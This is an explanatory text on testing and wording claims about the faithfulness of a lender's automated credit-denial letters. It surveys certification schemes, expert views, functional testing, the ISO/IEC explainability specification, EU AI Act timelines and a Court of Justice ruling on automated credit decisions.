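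### Wording the results

People usually overstate a test result by leaving out a condition of the test or by claiming a more attractive property than the one measured. The table gives examples for the main types of test.

| Test result | Justified statement | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| none of 299 randomly chosen letters fails | with 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of the letters in this period fail this test | our model is explainable |
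| one of 299 letters fails, and the plan allowed none | the sample doesn't support a limit of 1%, since the true rate could be up to about 1.6% | more than 1% of the letters fail |
| the explanations change when the model's weights are random | the explanations depend on the weights | the explanations show what the model has learned |
| removing the top-ranked factors lowers the score more than removing random ones | with this replacement value, the ranking is better than chance on average | each applicant receives the right reasons |
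| a language model mentions a planted cue in 90% of the cases where the cue changed its answer | the model usually mentions this cue | the model's reasoning is complete |
| volunteers with the letter predict 70% of decisions correctly, and those with a placebo 60% | the letter improved these predictions | applicants know how to get a loan |
| loan officers rate the explanations 6 out of 7 | the officers like the explanations | the officers notice when the model is wrong |
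| no decision changes when an auditor alters only the applicants' sex | the model didn't use this entry to decide the tested cases | the model doesn't discriminate |

A test report needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and to recognise when the result no longer applies. For a larger version of the credit model, it could read as follows:

> This report covers the letters that the lender sent between 1 July and 30 September 2026 to applicants denied by version 12 of its credit model. The tester drew 473 of the 9,400 letters at random. A letter passes if the model would approve the applicant with all the named factors set to their reference values, but would still deny her if any one of them kept its original value. The plan, fixed before the draw, allowed one failure. One letter failed because it named both high debt and a short history, although the debt alone had kept the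 applicant from approval. The lender has sent her a corrected letter. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of the letters in this period fail the test. The tester did not examine whether the applicants' data were correct, whether applicants understood the letters, or whether the model treats different groups fairly. The lender may apply this result to later letters only until 31 March 2027. It must stop earlier if it changes the model, the approval threshold, the reference values or the software that writes the letters, or if the share of denied applicants with a short history changes by more than five percentage points.

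The expiry date and the five percentage points are matters of judgement. The other expiry conditions follow from the test itself, because each can change which letters pass. Even before the expiry date, the 95% confidence applies only to the quarter from which the tester drew the sample. Using the result for later letters assumes that the applicants have stayed similar.

### What certification schemes and experts expect of explanations

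Certification bodies assess whole systems, so explanations are only a small part of their work. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe a scheme they developed with the Swiss certification company CertX. They analysed 38 documents, including technical standards, EU legislation and aviation guidance, and turned them into objectives that applicants for certification must meet. They also evaluated 95 technical methods for checking a model. It is unclear how many of these concern explanations, because the paper also gives 95 as the number of methods for reliability alone.

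The scheme has 29 objectives for transparency and 53 ways to show that a system meets them. One objective is to identify and document methods that satisfy the specified need for explanations. The lender could largely meet this objective by documenting that it uses Shapley values for the score, even though letters based on these values can fail the lender's own test. Forster and colleagues want people to review explanation methods and testers to evaluate them statistically, but their published example of an explainability objective contains no threshold.

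One of their suggestions would even produce wrong letters. For a linear model, the applicant for certification should specify the attributes most relevant to a decision, for instance those with the largest coefficients. But the coefficients are the same for everyone. Suppose the score is 3D + 2H, where D stands for high debt and H for a short history, and the lender denies every application with a score above 1. Someone with a short history and no debt would be told that high debt was the most relevant attribute.

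Their software for repeating tests is more useful for the letters. It reruns the technical tests whenever someone changes the model's code or the data, and a lender could use the same mechanism to detect when a test report has expired. Forster and colleagues tried the scheme on two image systems, one for skin lesions and one for vehicles on construction sites, neither of which involves explaining a rejection to the person who was turned down.

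Experts in the field doubt that explanation methods will play a large role in certification. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) base this finding in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* on 15 interviews they held between January and March 2024. They approached participants through their own networks, and all of the participants came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. On a scale from 0 to 4, six participants had the highest rating for expertise in certification and five for expertise in explainability, but only one had the highest rating in both.

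The participants found explanation methods useful for spotting errors and biases and for discussing a model with other experts. They often chose easy-to-use methods. Many used SHAP, for example, despite knowing the criticism of it. *AI Certification*, a later summary by Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, reports that explanation methods cannot fully establish whether a model is safe to use, and that the experts did not expect them to solve the certification problem soon. The experts had more hope for formal verification, which proves properties of a model, and for models that are transparent by design.

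Fifteen people from the researchers' networks can't show how common these views are. But all of them worked on explainability or certification, and several researched explanation methods, so one would expect them to favour the methods, which makes their doubts more convincing. One of their reasons, that it is difficult or even impossible to assess the quality of an explanation objectively, is too sweeping. It is true of a vague claim that an explanation is good, but whether a letter passes the lender's test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

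Fresz and colleagues expect certification to rely mainly on examining how a company develops its systems. In another study they summarise, practitioners often asked for clearly defined performance thresholds. A few standards already allow such thresholds. According to Fresz and colleagues, ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, recommends checking that a model bases its decisions on relevant data, and developers can use this check as a pass/fail criterion.

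### Testing the system instead of its explanations

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue that an assessment should rest on how well a system does its job. They say a draft of the EU's AI Act required a huge amount of documentation but no testable level of quality. They call it "at best naive and at worst grossly negligent" to create trust in insufficiently tested systems. Doms works for TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, so he has a professional interest in more testing, but the argument doesn't depend on his interest.

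They start from the fact that nobody can predict from the training process what a complex model will do. It may work on several similar cases and fail on another one in between. An assessor therefore needs three things:

1. a definition of the application precise enough that an independent expert would know how to draw a random case from it;
2. minimum performance requirements based on the harm that errors could do;
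3. a test of these requirements on randomly drawn cases that had no influence on the model's development.

For the credit model, the definition might cover applications for personal loans of up to £20,000 from people in Britain. The requirements might limit the default rate and the gap between groups in how often the model denies people who would have repaid. The assessor would then draw new applications after the lender had finished training the model. Nessler and colleagues reject fixed collections of test cases because developers would eventually learn what is in them and adapt their models to it.

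The letter test would miss the model that denies 60% of reliable recent immigrants and 10% of other reliable applicants, but a requirement on the difference between groups would expose it. However, the lender doesn't know which of the people it refused would have repaid. To find out, it would have to lend to a random sample of applicants whom the model would deny, and bear the losses. The test that Nessler and colleagues want is therefore more informative about whether the system deserves trust, but it can be much more expensive than the letter test.

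The main objection to relying on such tests is that they give affected people no reasons. Suppose a test shows that the model wrongly denies 2% of reliable applicants. A woman whose record contains someone else's missed payments can't tell from this figure that she is one of them, or what she needs to correct. She might find the error if she received a letter listing the missed payments. Nessler and colleagues propose that the provider give users the definition of the application, the risks and the test results. This information helps a loan officer decide how much to rely on the model, but it doesn't help an applicant dispute an individual decision.

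They could reply that a letter naming the wrong reasons doesn't help her either, and that only tests can show how often this happens. The lender's claim about its letters already has the three elements they ask for: a defined set of cases, a required pass rate and a random sample. They also say their approach applies to any measurable property of a model. The order of priority remains in dispute, because they put everything else second to tests of the function itself. This order makes sense for deciding whether to let the model make decisions at all. But once it does, the people it turns down need reasons, however good its average performance.

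### The international specification

In September 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability. It defines explainability as a property of a system that enables a given audience to understand the reasons for the system's behaviour. It lists what developers, auditors, regulators and affected people may want from explanations, and what to consider at each stage of a system's life, from first plans to retirement. Most of the document classifies and describes explanation methods, and an annex covers their limitations.

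The specification's clause on evaluating explanations takes up about two of its more than 60 pages. According to the scope published by ISO/IEC, the document describes methods and gives guidance on when to apply them. That scope includes no pass criteria, so a lender that cites the specification still has to choose and defend a measure and a threshold.

Its introduction calls evaluating trustworthiness the "overarching goal" of explainability. The example of the recent immigrants shows why this goal is too ambitious. Every explanation in that example is correct, but someone still has to compare the groups to find out that the model treats them very differently.

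### What EU law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13, one of two articles in the Act that deal with explanations, requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must also describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A lender that develops a model for its own use is both provider and deployer. Article 13 does not set a required level of faithfulness for explanations or mention a test of it.

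Article 86 gives people the right to ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only if the deployer made the decision using the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for credit, and if other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An explanation that names the wrong elements arguably isn't meaningful, but the article doesn't specify how to check whether the elements are right.

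The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed when these duties start. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), it came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13. These sections now apply to credit assessment from 2 December 2027 and to systems in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Neither date depends on when the technical standards are ready. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* adds that the Act's core requirements have not changed.

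A credit model already in use before 2 December 2027 falls under the new duties only if the lender significantly changes its design after that date. It isn't obvious whether monthly retraining would count as such a change. If it doesn't, a lender could use an old design for years without having to meet Article 13.

The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. It is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, and the original timetable, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*, set 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. On this reading, applicants can already use it. But the Omnibus postponed Section 1 of Chapter III, which contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that its model doesn't count as high-risk until December 2027 and that the right has no effect before then. A cautious lender would prepare now to answer requests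 under Article 86.

### The state of the European standards

Companies will mostly rely on harmonised standards to show that they comply. If a company follows a standard whose reference the European Commission has published, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission announced the first such standard for the AI Act on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that this standard, EN 18286:2026, covers the quality management system required by Article 17. A lender that follows it is presumed to have good procedures, but there is no presumption that its system meets Article 13, still less that its letters are faithful. This focus on procedures fits what Fresz and colleagues expected of certification.

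The standard closest to Article 13 is prEN 18229-2, on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists it as a draft with requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Two related drafts reached public comment only in 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 28 May as the submission date for the draft on logging, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October as the comment deadline for the one on human oversight.

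Outsiders also find it hard to follow the development of AI standards. In November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make it more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Until a harmonised standard for transparency exists, a lender has to make its own case that it meets Article 13. The Act lets the provider of a credit assessment system carry out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to examine that case before the lender uses the model.

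### The ruling on automated credit decisions

The strongest European requirement to give true reasons comes from data protection law, which already applies. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. She asked how the assessment worked. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of such automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 on what this right means.

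According to the Court, the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Explaining how far different personal data would have led to a different result may be enough. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the authority or court dealing with the case, which then decides how much the person may see.

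An explanation that misstates the procedure would therefore break the rule, even if it is plausible. The example of different data leading to a different result is a counterfactual explanation, which is the kind of statement the lender's test checks. A letter that passes the test may still need more detail to satisfy the Court, because naming the two factors alone doesn't explain the principles behind the score.

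However, the Court did not require companies to prove in advance that their explanations are faithful, and it named no measure or acceptable failure rate. Articles 13 and 86, EN 18286 and the stated scope of ISO/IEC TS 6254 set no such requirements either. Similarly, American adverse action notices must give accurate reasons but need not come with test results. A lender can therefore send letters for years without testing them. If an applicant disputes her letter, the lender has to show what its model did in her case, which a good average across other people's letters can't do. So from the day it sends the denial, the lender has to keep the version of the model that made the decision, the data it used and the runs that check her letter.
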